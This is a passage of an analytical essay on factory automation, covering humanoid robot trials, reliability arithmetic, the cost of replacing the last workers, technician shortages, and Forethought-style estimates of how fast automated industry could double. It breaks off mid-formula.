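BMW ran one of the longest factory trials at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Robots from the American company Figure took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them on a fixture, and an ordinary industrial robot welded them. Assembly Magazine reports that the Figure robots worked ten-hour weekday shifts, ran for 1,250 hours, loaded more than 90,000 parts and helped build more than 30,000 cars.

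According to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, the robot's targets were to finish each cycle in 84 seconds, load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles, and get through a shift without a person pausing or resetting it. At 84 seconds a cycle, the robots could have loaded about 161,000 parts in 1,250 hours. They loaded 56% of that, possibly because the line sometimes had no work for them. The trial lasted 11 months, according to Sellers (2026), in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*. Ten-hour weekdays over that period come to about 2,400 hours, so the robots presumably did not work full shifts throughout.

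BMW Group (2026) announced in June that Figure's next model was demonstrating a new job at Spartanburg while development continued. It also planned to start a pilot in Leipzig that summer, using the wheeled robot AEON in battery assembly and component manufacturing.

Xiaomi has published results from a three-hour trial in March 2026 in which two humanoid robots fitted nuts at its car plant, according to TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test* (2026). ChinaEVHome's *Xiaomi Humanoid Robot Hits 90.2% Success Rate in Auto Factory Pilot* (2026) reports that they kept to the line's 76-second cycle and succeeded 90.2% of the time, with the help of a separate model that adjusts the grip by touch. Three hours allow about 142 cycles, so roughly 14 would have failed.

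By July the success rate had risen to 98%, one percentage point below human workers, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026). The robot therefore failed about twice as often as a person, down from about ten times as often four months earlier. Xiaomi gave no cycle time, number of parts or level of autonomy for the new figure, according to Humanoid.guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task*. The robots also sorted interior panels and folded parts bins, both with 90% success.

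In November, Xiaomi reported its robots' first full eight-hour shift, at the panel-sorting station. Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Discloses Dual-Line Robotics Progress* (2026) says the robots met the day's production needs and corrected errors by themselves, and calls this an initial validation. Qué!'s *Los robots humanoides de Xiaomi ya trabajan 8 horas seguidas* (2026) mentions doubts about how much autonomy the company's video shows.

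The best figures come from AgiBot, a Shanghai robot maker, in a press release that AAP carried in April. AgiBot claims a success rate above 99.9%, up to 310 units an hour and less than 4% downtime over 140 hours of operation. It also says each operation takes 19–20 seconds, which allows only about 185 operations an hour, so each operation must handle more than one unit or the output must come from more than one robot. At full speed, 140 hours would produce about 43,000 units and up to 43 failures, or about one every three hours. AgiBot claims "minimal human intervention" but does not say how many interventions there were.

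Sellers cites a stock-market filing in which Agility reports that its humanoid robot Digit moved about 25,000 crates at plants of the parts maker Schaeffler with roughly 98% accuracy. If that means Digit moved 98% of the crates correctly, it made errors with about 500.

Most of these robots are slower than people. The Shenzhen company UBTech told the Financial Times in January 2026 that its Walker S2 was 30–50% as productive as a person, and only in jobs such as stacking boxes and checking quality. Unitree has worked with car factories since 2024, but its founder, Wang Xingxing, says its robots there do only simple assembly, less efficiently than people, and need retraining for each new task, according to Gasgoo's *With Bolt's Record Broken, Why Are Humanoid Robots Still Struggling* (2026). Xiaomi's robots kept pace with their line, but they did not need to be very fast, because the line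 allows 76 seconds for a pair of nuts.

### Shipments, trials and promises

Robot makers shipped nearly 25,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to figures from the research firm IDC that Sellers cites. About 70% went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and centres that collect training data. Another firm, Counterpoint, counted just over 22,000, of which 12.8% went into manufacturing and 4.9% into warehouses and logistics. Those two uses together took about 3,900 humanoids in six months, while factories installed roughly 300,000 ordinary industrial robots every six months in 2025.

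In August 2025, the parts maker Fulin bought nearly 100 wheeled, two-armed AgiBot robots to work as what the Shanghai government's *Shanghai-made robots become full-time factory workers* (2025) calls "full-time employees". The purchase suggests that Fulin expected the robots to be useful, but it doesn't show how much work they do. Galaxy General makes the stronger claim that its robots have directly replaced people in handling and picking at the battery maker CATL since March 2026.

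Other large numbers are for planned deployments. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) describes an agreement for GXO, a warehouse operator, to deploy up to 1,000 humanoids from Apptronik, a Texan robot maker, over four years. Trials start in 2027. The rollout depends on the robots meeting targets for productivity, safety and operation, and GXO need not take any if they fail.

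Hyundai is still training its Atlas humanoids to move and sort parts at its plant in Georgia, and its plan for about 25,000 robots is long-term, according to RFID World's *宝马丰田试岗人形机器人* (2026). In January the company said Atlas would start sorting parts for production in 2028 and doing assembly in 2030. Foxconn was also still planning in 2025, when its chairman said humanoids would soon help make AI servers in Houston.

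Tesla has gone furthest in preparing to make humanoids in large numbers. Musk told investors in January 2026 that Tesla's Optimus robots were not yet doing a material amount of work in its factories. By October, Tesla had begun building them on a production line. Sellers reports that Musk expected to need at least a year to reach 20,000 robots a week, and expected to start selling them to other companies around the end of 2027. The production line shows that Tesla is confident in the robot, but not that the robot can do tasks such as sorting parts well.

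Forecasts differ widely. Wan Xin of UQI, a joint venture of UBTech, thinks Chinese car factories could need at least 750,000 humanoids within three to five years, assuming robots replace 15% of their workers. The research firm Gartner predicted in January that fewer than 20 companies would have humanoids in production in manufacturing and supply chains by 2028. Both forecasts could be badly wrong, since Wan has robots to sell and Gartner made its prediction before Xiaomi's and AgiBot's results.

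### What a 99% success rate means

In 2024, Figure's robot made up to 1,000 placements a day at BMW, according to BimmerLife's *Humanoid Robot Figure 02 Flexes Upgrades at BMW Plant Spartanburg* (2024). A robot that does 1,000 operations a shift and succeeds at 99% of them fails about ten times. If a person takes two minutes to fix each failure, that is 20 minutes of work a shift, which a factory could easily staff.

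The cost example earlier assumed one supervisor for every 20 robots. At a 99% success rate, those robots would need 200 rescues a shift, which would take the supervisor nearly seven of the eight hours. At 90%, one supervisor could look after only about two robots. The example therefore requires a success rate of about 99% for robots working at that pace.

Failures add up faster when a product passes through many stations. If each of n stations succeeds with probability p, and failures are independent, the share of units that get through without help is p^n. The table shows a line of 50 stations that makes 1,000 units a shift.

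| Success rate per operation | Units that need no help | Rescues per shift | Human time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 500 | 17 hours |
| 99.9% | 95% | 50 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 5 | 10 minutes |

At a 99% success rate, the line would need at least two people just to handle failures, and it couldn't make 1,000 units in a shift if every failure stopped the whole line. A 99.9% success rate is enough for a near-autonomous factory, because one person could handle the failures and still have most of the shift free.

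An autonomous factory needs far more reliable robots. Its 50 stations perform 50,000 operations a shift, so for a 90% chance of a shift with no rescues, each robot could fail only about once in 475,000 operations. Even the failure rate AgiBot claims, one in 1,000, is several hundred times too high.

A robot that notices its mistakes and tries again could close much of this gap. If it fails 1% of the time but corrects nine in ten failures, it needs help only once in 1,000 operations. BMW's targets seem to have depended on this kind of self-correction. A ten-hour shift has about 430 cycles, so a 1% failure rate would mean about four bad loads, but the target was zero interventions. Xiaomi's workers also get about one nut operation in 100 wrong, but their station would still count as reliable because they can usually fix the mistake.

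Retrying doesn't help when the robot does not notice a failure, which then ends up as a defect in the product. Every retry can also fail if a batch of parts is badly made. Failures would then come in clusters instead of independently, and several stations might need help at once.

Proving such reliability also takes a long time. A robot must complete about 3,000 operations without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000. A perfect record over the 142 or so cycles of Xiaomi's first trial would have shown only that the failure rate was below about 2%. Showing a rate below one in 475,000 would take about 1.4 million operations without a failure. One robot would need 1,400 shifts to complete them, but 50 identical robots could do it in 28.

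### Humanoids or purpose-built machines

Factories have doors, stairs, shelves and tools designed for human bodies, so a humanoid robot can in principle take a worker's place without changes to the building. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* therefore describes the shape as an advantage in existing plants, including for inspecting equipment reached by stairs and catwalks.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for work on nanotechnology, argues in AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation* that humanoid robots are a poor choice for advanced manufacturing. Simpler machines already perform most motions in factories, and humanoids would fill the jobs left over in plants designed for people. In a plant designed from scratch, engineers could divide production into a long series of simple motions and build a device for each.

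Drexler's example is a product that takes 1,000 motions to make. A firm could buy 1,000 general-purpose robots and have each make whole products, or it could pass the product along a chain of 1,000 devices that each make one motion. If each device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and moves ten times as fast, the chain makes 1,000 times as many products per dollar spent on machines.

The example leaves out the cost of designing the devices. If each of the 1,000 devices cost $10,000 to design, the chain would cost $10 million before anyone built it, enough to buy 333 robots at $30,000 each. A firm that needed only 50 robots would do better to buy them, especially if next year's product required a new chain. Each step in the chain also has to be extremely reliable. If each of 1,000 steps succeeded 99.99% of the time, about one product in ten would still have a fault during production.

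Drexler expects AI to lower the design cost, since it could design the machines and program the tools that make their parts. He is probably right about products that factories make by the million with few changes. The case for general-purpose robots is stronger where the product changes often, the plant already exists, or the job is rare, such as clearing a jam in a chain of 1,000 devices.

Robot makers have started to move away from a fully human shape. AEON and the AgiBot robots at Fulin have wheels, which are cheaper and steadier than legs on a flat factory floor, and AEON can swap its hands for grippers or scanning tools. Gartner expects purpose-built wheeled robots to outperform humanoids in busy warehouses for now.

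### If AI could do every remote job

Robots might improve much faster if AI reached human level at other work. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation require the skills needed to control a machine, namely real-time control, spatial reasoning, predicting how objects move and continual learning. Binder does not think hardware would be an obstacle either, since people already do skilled work through remote manipulators, and amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook that has no sense of touch.

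The argument depends largely on whether "every remote job" includes operating machines from a distance, as some people already do with underwater vehicles and surgical robots. If it does, an AI that matches people at every remote job can control robots by definition. If the phrase covers only work at a keyboard, the conclusion depends on how well skills transfer. AI systems have recently been much better at mathematics and programming than at handling objects, so one ability does not automatically bring the other. Binder would reply that today's systems are not yet AGI. That is true, but it also means that their success at desk work is little evidence of when robots will become capable.

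The need for touch is a serious objection to the idea that robots can do these tasks. McKinsey points out that people combine touch and vision when they handle things, and that robots come close to human precision only under controlled conditions. Xiaomi added touch sensing even for a job as small as fitting a nut. Binder's examples show that people can work without touch, but doing so is usually slower, which would raise the cost of a robot's work.

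Having a skilled person steer a robot can help separate the limits of its hardware from those of its AI. Better AI should eventually be able to do any job the person can do at full speed, but it may not help with a job the person fumbles until someone builds a better hand. Ai and colleagues ran this kind of test with shirt folding, on a robot for which π0.7 had no laundry training. The model did about as well as expert operators did on their first attempts. A much more intelligent AI might therefore not fold shirts much better without better grippers, although operators usually improve with practice and an AI presumably would too.

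Robot hands are improving. Parada reports that Gemini Robotics 2 can tie knots and seal a plastic bag using a five-fingered hand with 22 independent movements, which is within the range of about 20–27 that McKinsey gives for human hands. But Parada says speed and precision need more work.

Robots' motors wear out however capable the AI controlling them is. Figure has said that the forearm failed more often than any other part of its robots at BMW. McKinsey reports that most humanoids run for only two to four hours on a charge, but this is less of a problem in a factory than elsewhere, because robots can swap batteries or, if they stay in one place, use mains power. Wear matters more, because hands packed with small motors and cables have to survive millions of grasps. Better AI could handle parts more gently and detect faults earlier, but a robot that breaks down every month would still need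 a person or another machine to repair it.

A shortage of data limits today's models, but it is a weaker objection to Binder. Xiaomi's researchers found that adding data improved their model more than making it larger did, and concluded that data was the main bottleneck. Yet they had 100,000 hours of recordings, not much less than the roughly 117,000 hours a 20-year-old has spent awake. A 20-year-old can load a machine after watching somebody do it once, so people must learn far more from each hour. An AI that could learn any remote job as quickly as a person would presumably have closed much of that gap in learning, and every robot it controlled would supply more data.

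Without such an AI, progress depends on collecting recordings and running trials, so forecasts are vague. Wang thinks a breakthrough for robots like the one ChatGPT brought for language is at least two or three years away, and possibly ten.

An AI that could do every remote job could also automate a factory by redesigning its products and machines, because design is a remote job. If a robot could not handle a loose cable, the AI could redesign the product to need fewer cables, or design a feeder that presents each one in the same shape, as Philips did with the wire in its shavers. An old-fashioned robot arm could then do the remaining work.

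## Why the last workers may be the most expensive to replace

Even if machines could do all the remaining factory jobs, an owner would still have to decide whether automating them was worth the money. A firm that has automated 90% of its work has little left to save on wages, and the jobs it left until last are likely to be the hardest to automate.

### Where a plant with 100 workers stops

Suppose a plant employs 100 people for 2,000 hours a year each, and their jobs are divided into tenths from easiest to hardest to automate. Automating a job in the easiest tenth costs $4,500 a year, counting everything in the break-even formula, and the cost per job doubles every two tenths. The table shows what the firm gains each year from automating one job in each tenth.

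| Tenth of the jobs | Machine cost per job | Gain if workers cost $8 an hour | Gain if workers cost $40 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $4,500 | $11,500 | $75,500 |
| 2nd | $6,400 | $9,600 | $73,600 |
| 3rd | $9,000 | $7,000 | $71,000 |
| 4th | $12,700 | $3,300 | $67,300 |
| 5th | $18,000 | −$2,000 | $62,000 |
| 6th | $25,500 | −$9,500 | $54,500 |
| 7th | $36,000 | −$20,000 | $44,000 |
| 8th | $50,900 | −$34,900 | $29,100 |
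| 9th | $72,000 | −$56,000 | $8,000 |
| 10th | $101,800 | −$85,800 | −$21,800 |

When labour costs $8 an hour, the firm automates 40 jobs and keeps 60 workers, but at $40 an hour it automates 90 and keeps ten. At the higher wage, this cuts its yearly bill for workers and machines from $8 million to about $3.15 million. Replacing the last ten workers would raise the bill by about $220,000, so the firm would do it only if those workers cost more than $51 an hour.

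If the firm cannot hire anyone at any wage, it has to compare the cost of the machines with what the plant earns after materials and other costs. Automating all 100 jobs costs about $3.37 million a year. A plant that earns $5 million can afford this. One that earns $3.3 million would stay open with ten workers at $40 an hour but close without them. If there is an essential job that no machine can do, the plant closes however much it earns.

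The assumption that costs rise steeply is plausible because the last jobs in a plant tend to be few and varied. Suppose a plant needs an electrician for 200 hours a year. A contractor at $100 an hour would charge $20,000, while a repair robot might cost $30,000 a year. The robot would make more sense if it could travel between ten plants.

Jobs that involve looking at images provide some evidence of this pattern. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* estimates how much of each occupation's visual work computer vision could profitably take over. Automation is most profitable for simple inspection, where the system sorts things into fewer than ten categories on average. Zoologists have two automatable tasks, which take up about 13% of their time, but fully automating either would cost too much because the models are expensive to develop and people still have to interpret the results.

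The American telephone company AT&T took almost sixty years to replace its operators. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, date the invention of mechanical call switching to 1889 and AT&T's first dial telephones to 1919. Dial service replaced the last local operators, on an island off California, in 1978. AT&T had plenty of capital and made its own equipment, but it also had to change its billing, prices, accounting and much else that depended on how calls were connected. Automatic switching also saved far less in small exchanges, where operators had few possible connections to make. A factory's odd jobs are like those small exchanges because a machine can do them but has too little work to pay for itself.

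General-purpose robots could change this. If the robots that assemble a product could also repair the line, the last ten jobs might cost little more to automate than the first ten. At a flat $20,000 a job, the firm paying $40 an hour would replace everyone and the firm paying $8 would replace nobody. Factories therefore end up nearly rather than fully autonomous partly because each machine is good at only a few things.

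### Linked tasks and the people who remain

The example treats each job separately, but factory tasks depend on one another. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, models production as a series of tasks in which a mistake in any one can ruin the product. The name refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one of them, the O-ring seals, malfunctioned in the cold. Leaving out capital, the expected value of a product is

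V × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where V is its value if nothing goes wrong and each q is the average share of that value that survives one task.

Suppose a $100 product goes through ten tasks, each done by a person with a q of 0.95. Its expected value is about $60. If the person on the last task improves to 0.99, the value rises by about $2.50. Now suppose machines do the other nine tasks with a q of 0.999. The same improvement adds almost $4, because fewer products reach that person already spoiled.

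A careful worker is therefore worth more to a plant whose other steps are reliable. Kremer shows that firms with the best people in all the other tasks will bid the most for a good person in the last one. In 2015, the economist David Autor extended this argument from good colleagues to good machines, in a passage that *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes. Kremer also assumes that two mediocre workers cannot replace one good one, which seems roughly true of electricians.

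In a version of Kremer's model where each stage builds on the one before, the most skilled workers end up in the later stages, because a mistake there destroys something more valuable. If the remaining people in a plant do final assembly or testing, replacing them with a machine that makes slightly more mistakes could therefore be costly.

Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* (2026) adds the worker's limited time to Kremer's model. When machines take over some of a worker's tasks, the worker can give more attention to the rest. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* sets out the model's formulas, and a small example shows how they work. A technician has eight hours to divide among four tasks. The quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and output is the four qualities multiplied together. A machine can do any of the tasks at a quality of 2, which the technician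 would need two hours to match.

| Tasks done by machines | Technician's hours on each remaining task | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 16 |
| 1 | 2.67 | 38 |
| 2 | 4 | 64 |
| 3 | 8 | 64 |
| 4 | none | 16 |

Output quadruples when machines do two or three of the tasks, but returns to its original level when they do all four. To replace the technician without losing output, the last machine would need a quality of 8, four times what was enough for the others. Partial automation can therefore delay full automation. The example exaggerates this effect because quality in the model keeps rising with the time spent on a task, whereas a technician who spends all day checking one bearing soon has nothing left to check.

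The same reasoning implies higher pay for the remaining workers. Bessen, Denk and Meng (2022) argue in *The Remainder Effect* that automation raises the return to skill on the tasks that people keep. In *Automation, Partial and Full*, Growiec (2021) models a task with two essential parts. As long as machines can do only one part, adding machines raises wages, and workers' share of income climbs towards 100%. Once machines can do both parts, adding machines pushes that share towards zero.

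High pay also gives the firm a reason to automate the job. Imas supposes that automating a task costs $10 million. If the job has 20 tasks, the firm still needs the worker after automating the first, but it saves the whole salary when it automates the last. For 1,000 technicians who cost $80,000 a year each, automating the first task frees time worth at most $4 million a year, while automating the last would save $80 million a year and pay for itself in under seven weeks.

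That jump often doesn't occur, because a factory can combine what remains of several jobs. If each technician has only one task left out of 20, one technician can do that task for 20 machines, and the firm needs 50 technicians instead of 1,000. Automating the last task then saves $4 million a year, no more than automating the first. The jump occurs only for posts that the plant must fill however little work there is, such as a night watch over dangerous equipment.

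Other links between tasks make the last step more attractive to automate. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) includes the cost of handing work from one step to the next. If a person does one step in the middle of an automated line, automating that step removes two handoffs, one to the person and one back to the machines. *Workflows and Automation* examines tasks that workers learn from. A technician who runs a machine every day gets better at finding its faults, so a firm may keep the technician running it even when that work could be automated. Once fault-finding can be automated too, the firm can automate both tasks, and output rises more than it did when the first few steps were automated.

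Investors may also concentrate on whatever is holding production back. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that improve with data. If all the tasks are needed together, capital flows towards those with the least data, and automation keeps spreading. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), by contrast, people keep an essential physical task if doing all their work by machine would take more computing power than exists. That limit applies to an economy, however, and a single factory can buy more computing power.

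The last workers contribute more, which pushes their pay up, but the cost of a machine that could do the job limits how far it can rise, as in Restrepo's model. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, considers the net effect on wages hard to predict once full automation becomes credible.

### Savings from having no people on site

The case for removing the last workers is stronger if the plant can then do without everything it provides for them. The table gives guesses at the resulting savings for the 100-worker plant, based on roughly American prices and an assumed area of 5,000 square metres.

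| Saving | Assumption | Value per year |
|---|---|---|
| Aisles, break rooms and toilets | a fifth of the floor, at $100 per square metre | $100,000 |
| Safety fences, gates and sensors | $200,000, spread over ten years at 10% | $33,000 |
| Heating and cooling | 60% of a bill of $10 per square metre | $30,000 |
| Lighting | 8 watts per square metre for 6,000 hours at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour | $24,000 |
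| Total | | $187,000 |

Without these savings, replacing the last ten workers would lose the firm about $220,000 a year. The savings nearly cover that loss, but the firm gets most of them only when the last person leaves.

Turning off the lighting, heating and cooling in American factories would save less than 0.2% of the value of what they make, because these use roughly a sixth of the factories' electricity, and electricity costs only about 1% of that value. Some plants could not turn off the cooling, because they machine parts to within a few micrometres and a metre of steel grows by about 12 micrometres for each degree of warming.

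Shift work costs much more. Keeping one person in a plant at every hour of the year takes about 4.4 full-time workers, or $350,000 a year at $40 an hour. Avoiding that cost is the biggest saving from an empty building, but a plant can get most of it without becoming autonomous, by running unattended at night as Fabco-Air does.

If a new plant designed for machines needed only half the floor space, the savings would rise to about $340,000 a year, enough to justify replacing the last ten workers. Binder points out that engineers designed today's production methods around human hands, and that a robot could have a tool mounted directly on its arm instead of gripping one made for a person. Removing the aisles and workstations from an existing plant means stopping production.

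This matters in the United States, where most manufacturers are automating old plants. Robert Atkinson, founder of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, told the Financial Times that refitting old factories is harder than equipping new ones, which is what China does. He warned that at the current pace the United States might take 25 or 30 years to build what it needs.

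### The shortage of technicians

Automation also creates work, and people who can do it are hard to find. The Alliance for America's Skilled Trades, a group of companies led by Ford, estimates that the United States needs about 1.7 million more skilled tradespeople each year. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘A very leaky pipeline’*, reports that openings will continue at this rate until 2035, as older workers retire and younger ones leave. The biggest shortfalls are in industrial machinery mechanics and electricians, the two trades an automated factory needs most.

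*Despite rise of AI, more skilled trades training needed, industry leaders say* (The 74, 2026) reports that schools and registered apprenticeships fill only 55% of the need for skilled trades workers, and that only 55% of the people who start training finish it. If both figures cover the same programmes, eliminating dropouts would be enough to meet the whole need. Some trainees leave because they are unpaid during training or lack childcare or transport. Solving these problems would cost less than building a robot electrician and would weaken the case for one.

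The staffing firm Randstad analysed more than 50 million job advertisements and found that demand for robotics technicians rose by 107% since late 2022, and for industrial automation technicians by 51%. Demand for traditional skilled trades rose by 27% over four years. Randstad earns money by filling such jobs, and demand for robotics technicians started from a small base. Factories also compete for these workers with data centres, which need electricians and cooling engineers.

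A plant that automates because it has lost its assembly workers may therefore end up short of technicians instead. It can usually keep going at a slower pace if ten of 100 assemblers leave, but if a few of its ten technicians leave, repairs are delayed on every machine. The 100-station line in the earlier example runs 92% of the time if a technician clears each jam in ten minutes, but only 80% if overworked technicians take half an hour.

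A shortage of technicians gives the firm a reason to replace them, but it also raises the cost of the machines they install and maintain. Suppose technicians' wages make up half the cost of automating the last ten jobs and rise in step with the pay of the ten workers. The firm would then replace the ten only when they cost about $70 an hour, instead of $51.

AI could ease the shortage by diagnosing faults. If a technician spends one hour of a two-hour repair finding the fault, instant diagnosis would let them do twice as many repairs. It could also let less skilled people do the work. Gans describes a framework by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson in which automating the expert part of a job lets more people do the rest, so wages tend to fall. Automating the routine part leaves work that fewer people are qualified to do, and wages tend to rise. Diagnosis is often the expert part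 of a repair, so AI should make technicians less scarce wherever the repair itself is simple.

Specialists are scarce, but with remote support one could guide repairs at dozens of plants without travelling. Someone on site would still have to do the physical work, and jobs such as changing worn cutting tips or clearing tangled metal shavings often need no diagnosis. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, describes technicians' jobs in Britain as among the most resistant to AI and automation. For now, AI looks more likely to reduce the number of technicians each plant needs than to replace them all.

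### Binder's one task in twenty

Binder argues that output could still grow a lot even if a few tasks resist automation. If people still have to do one task in 20, those who used to do the other 19 can move to it, so output could grow twentyfold before workers ran short. A plant that once needed 100 people would need five, so the same 100 people could staff 20 plants.

The arithmetic is correct if the remaining task takes one-twentieth of the labour and everyone can do it equally well. If only some of the freed workers take it up, or they are less productive than the existing ones, then

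possible growth in output = 1 + 19 × share who move × relative productivity

If half of the freed workers start training, 55% of those finish, and all who finish are as good as the existing workers, output can grow about sixfold. If only one in five retrains and those who do are half as productive as the existing workers, output can grow 2.9-fold. That is still a very large increase, so Binder's argument holds even if retraining goes quite badly, though the increase would be well below twentyfold.

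One in twenty is a realistic share for maintenance. The United States has a little over half a million industrial machinery mechanics, maintenance workers and millwrights, equal to about 4% of its manufacturing workforce, although some of them work outside manufacturing. If only these jobs were left, the country would have to retrain nearly all its other factory workers as mechanics to reach Binder's figure. It could also recruit people who had lost office jobs, who are not included in Binder's ratio if it applies only to factories.

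Training time is a tighter constraint than the number of workers. An electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years. Binder calculates that a fully automated economy would double its output about every year. At that rate, output would grow twentyfold in a little over four years, before many of the new electricians had qualified. But Binder expects the first doubling of overall production to take several years, and AI instruction could shorten the training.

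Workers also have to be where the plants are. The 74 reports that Ohio and Rhode Island need machinery mechanics more than any other tradespeople, while Kentucky's need for them is moderate. Arizona has added 73,000 trade jobs since 2019 but trains far too few people, and New York has lost 40,000 trade jobs. Tradespeople do move between states, but not in huge numbers. Texas and North Carolina have a net gain of about 5,000 from migration, and New York has a net loss of about 9,000. An owner could instead build new plants near the workers if power, land and suppliers were available there.

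Even with these limits, Binder makes a strong case that production could expand a great deal before anyone automated the last tasks. The factories in this case are near-autonomous, because each of the 20 plants still has five people in it. The freed workers would also compete for the technicians' jobs and hold down their pay. If pay at the 100-worker plant fell from $40 to $20 an hour, the firm would do best with 30 workers instead of ten.

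Binder thinks people will probably have worked out how to automate the last tasks by the time output has grown twentyfold. The arithmetic neither supports nor contradicts this engineering forecast, but growth would strengthen the incentive to automate. Once 100 people are staffing 20 plants, an owner who wants to open a twenty-first has to outbid other owners for technicians or find a machine that can do their job.

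## What changes when automated factories build automated factories

An owner who cannot find technicians for another plant needs machines to do their jobs. If people make those machines, a shortage of workers raises their price and limits how many the owner can buy, but the shortage has little effect on either if automated factories make them.

One autonomous factory could not build another on its own. A robot plant buys motors, chips, steel and electricity, and it would soon stop if its suppliers had no workers. Forethought expects self-replication to come from a set of factories that make parts for each other's machines, not from robots that copy themselves. Mines, power stations and building sites would need to be automated too.

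### When machine prices stop following wages

Salter objected that expensive labour makes machines expensive as well, because workers build them. Suppose a robot takes h hours of work throughout its supply chain, at a wage of w, plus m dollars of everything else. Its price is then m + h × w. Now suppose robots do that work, and each robot does H hours of human work before it wears out. Each hour of robot work uses up 1/H of a robot, so the price p is

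p = m + h × p / H, which gives p = m / (1 − h/H)

The wage no longer appears in the formula. Take a $30,000 robot that needs 500 hours of work at $30 an hour and $15,000 of everything else. The robot in the earlier example does 1,800 hours of human work a year for five years, so H is 9,000 and the price falls to about $15,900. If wages double, a robot that people make costs $45,000, while one that robots make still costs $15,900. (Interest, repair and computing would add to the price, but they need not bring wages back in.)

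Wages still affect the cost of a machine if people keep some of the jobs involved in making it. If wages make up 10% of that cost, doubling them makes workers 82% more expensive relative to the machine, compared with 100% if no people were employed. Salter's argument is therefore almost as weak when a few people remain in the supply chain as when none do.

Binder estimates in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* (2026) that robots and computing could replace a worker for roughly 8% of today's American wage. For a worker who costs $30 an hour, that is $2.40 an hour, less than a Vietnamese factory worker costs. The estimate assumes a $30,000 robot that works almost without a break and does the work of about four people, so it depends on abilities that robots do not have yet.

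Fast growth would also create its own labour shortage. The world has very roughly 450 million factory workers. At today's staffing levels, three doublings of factory capacity would require 3.6 billion, about the whole world's labour force. An industry able to double every year would need to automate its factories even if wages were low and no country's population were shrinking.

### Forethought's two estimates

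Such an industry's potential growth rate depends on how long its equipment takes to produce an equal amount of equipment. In May 2025, Forethought estimated this doubling time in two ways, assuming today's machinery and plenty of AI to run it.

One estimate, from a Forethought note, divides the value of factories' capital by the value they add each year. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Gross Domestic Product* (2026) puts American manufacturing's value added at $2.67 trillion in 2022. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which republishes the bureau's data, puts the sector's fixed assets at $5.46 trillion. The ratio is 2.05 years. Forethought's note misprints both figures in billions instead of trillions, but this does not affect the ratio.

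Forethought then adjusts its estimate of the doubling time to roughly a year or less. The ratio leaves out the cost of labour, but running factories day and night should more than offset the cost of the robots. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which lengthens the estimate slightly. Better management by AI could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four.

The ratio also ignores compounding and wear. If new equipment immediately starts making more equipment, the doubling time falls from 2.05 to 1.4 years. If 10% of all equipment also wears out each year, the doubling time is 1.8 years. Chemical companies, including drug makers, hold 27% of the $5.46 trillion, so it probably includes a lot of research and software, which cost almost nothing to copy.

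A bigger difficulty is that many of these factories make food, medicine or fuel, which can't become part of a new factory. Those that make machinery depend on mines and power stations, but the ratio leaves out the capital invested in them.

Forethought's other estimate is that a $100,000 humanoid robot would earn back its price in five months. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. The estimate assumes that the robot works three times the hours and is twice as productive per hour, so it does $240,000 of work a year.

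This is too fast, because the robot's price is based on a maker that already has a factory and can spread the factory's cost over many years. Suppose the factory accounts for $10,000 of the $100,000, spread over ten years. If the number of robots is to double in one year, the factory's whole cost has to be recovered in that year, so its share rises to $100,000. The robot then costs $190,000, which takes nine and a half months to earn. Building factories in weeks instead of a year or two would add far more to the cost.

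These penalties become small at a doubling time of about two years, so Forethought raises its estimate to one to two years. It then lowers the estimate to a year or less, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay may be half the cost of making a robot. Forethought trusts this method less than the other. The report's main text gives about a year, but the appendix ends by suggesting "a few years".

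The five-month figure also depends on very good robots. A robot that works around the clock at half of human speed, with 90% uptime, does about $79,000 of work a year and takes 15 months to earn back its price before any corrections. The value of its work would also fall if robots pushed wages down, but building another robot would still take the same number of robot-hours.

The earnings of existing robots need not pay for new ones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that outside investors will buy robots faster than the robots earn back their cost, until the market is full. The speed at which factories can build robots would then limit growth.

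Forethought also expects growth to speed up as robots get cheaper to make, with the growth rate doubling after every one to five doublings of the robot population. If it took three, and the first three doublings took a year each, the next three would take six months each, the three after that three months each, and so on. The robot population would become infinite within six years, which is impossible, so something must limit how short the doubling time can get. Forethought suggests a limit of days or weeks, because fruit-fly populations can double in days. But fruit flies are made of living cells, so they are weak evidence of how fast factories made of steel and concrete could multiply.

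### Counting what every industry needs

Input-output analysis includes the mines and power stations left out so far. The economist Wassily Leontief developed it in the 1930s to record what each industry buys from every other. It can be used to calculate a growth rate, as a small example shows.

Suppose an economy has only machine shops and steelworks. Each machine in a shop makes one new machine a year, using two tonnes of steel. Each machine in a steelworks makes four tonnes of steel a year. Making 100 machines a year therefore takes 100 machines in the shops and 50 in the steelworks.

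Those 150 machines produce 100 new ones a year. If 10% wear out each year, 15 of the new machines are replacements and 85 are additions, so the stock grows 57% a year. If each addition starts work as soon as it is finished, the economy doubles in about 15 months.

If each machine needed a worker and the workforce were fixed, extra machines would have no one to run them. Building a robot to run each new machine would remove that limit. If the robot took a tenth as much capacity to make as the machine, the doubling time would rise only from 15 to 16 months.

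With many industries, the same calculation becomes

x = A x + D x + g K x

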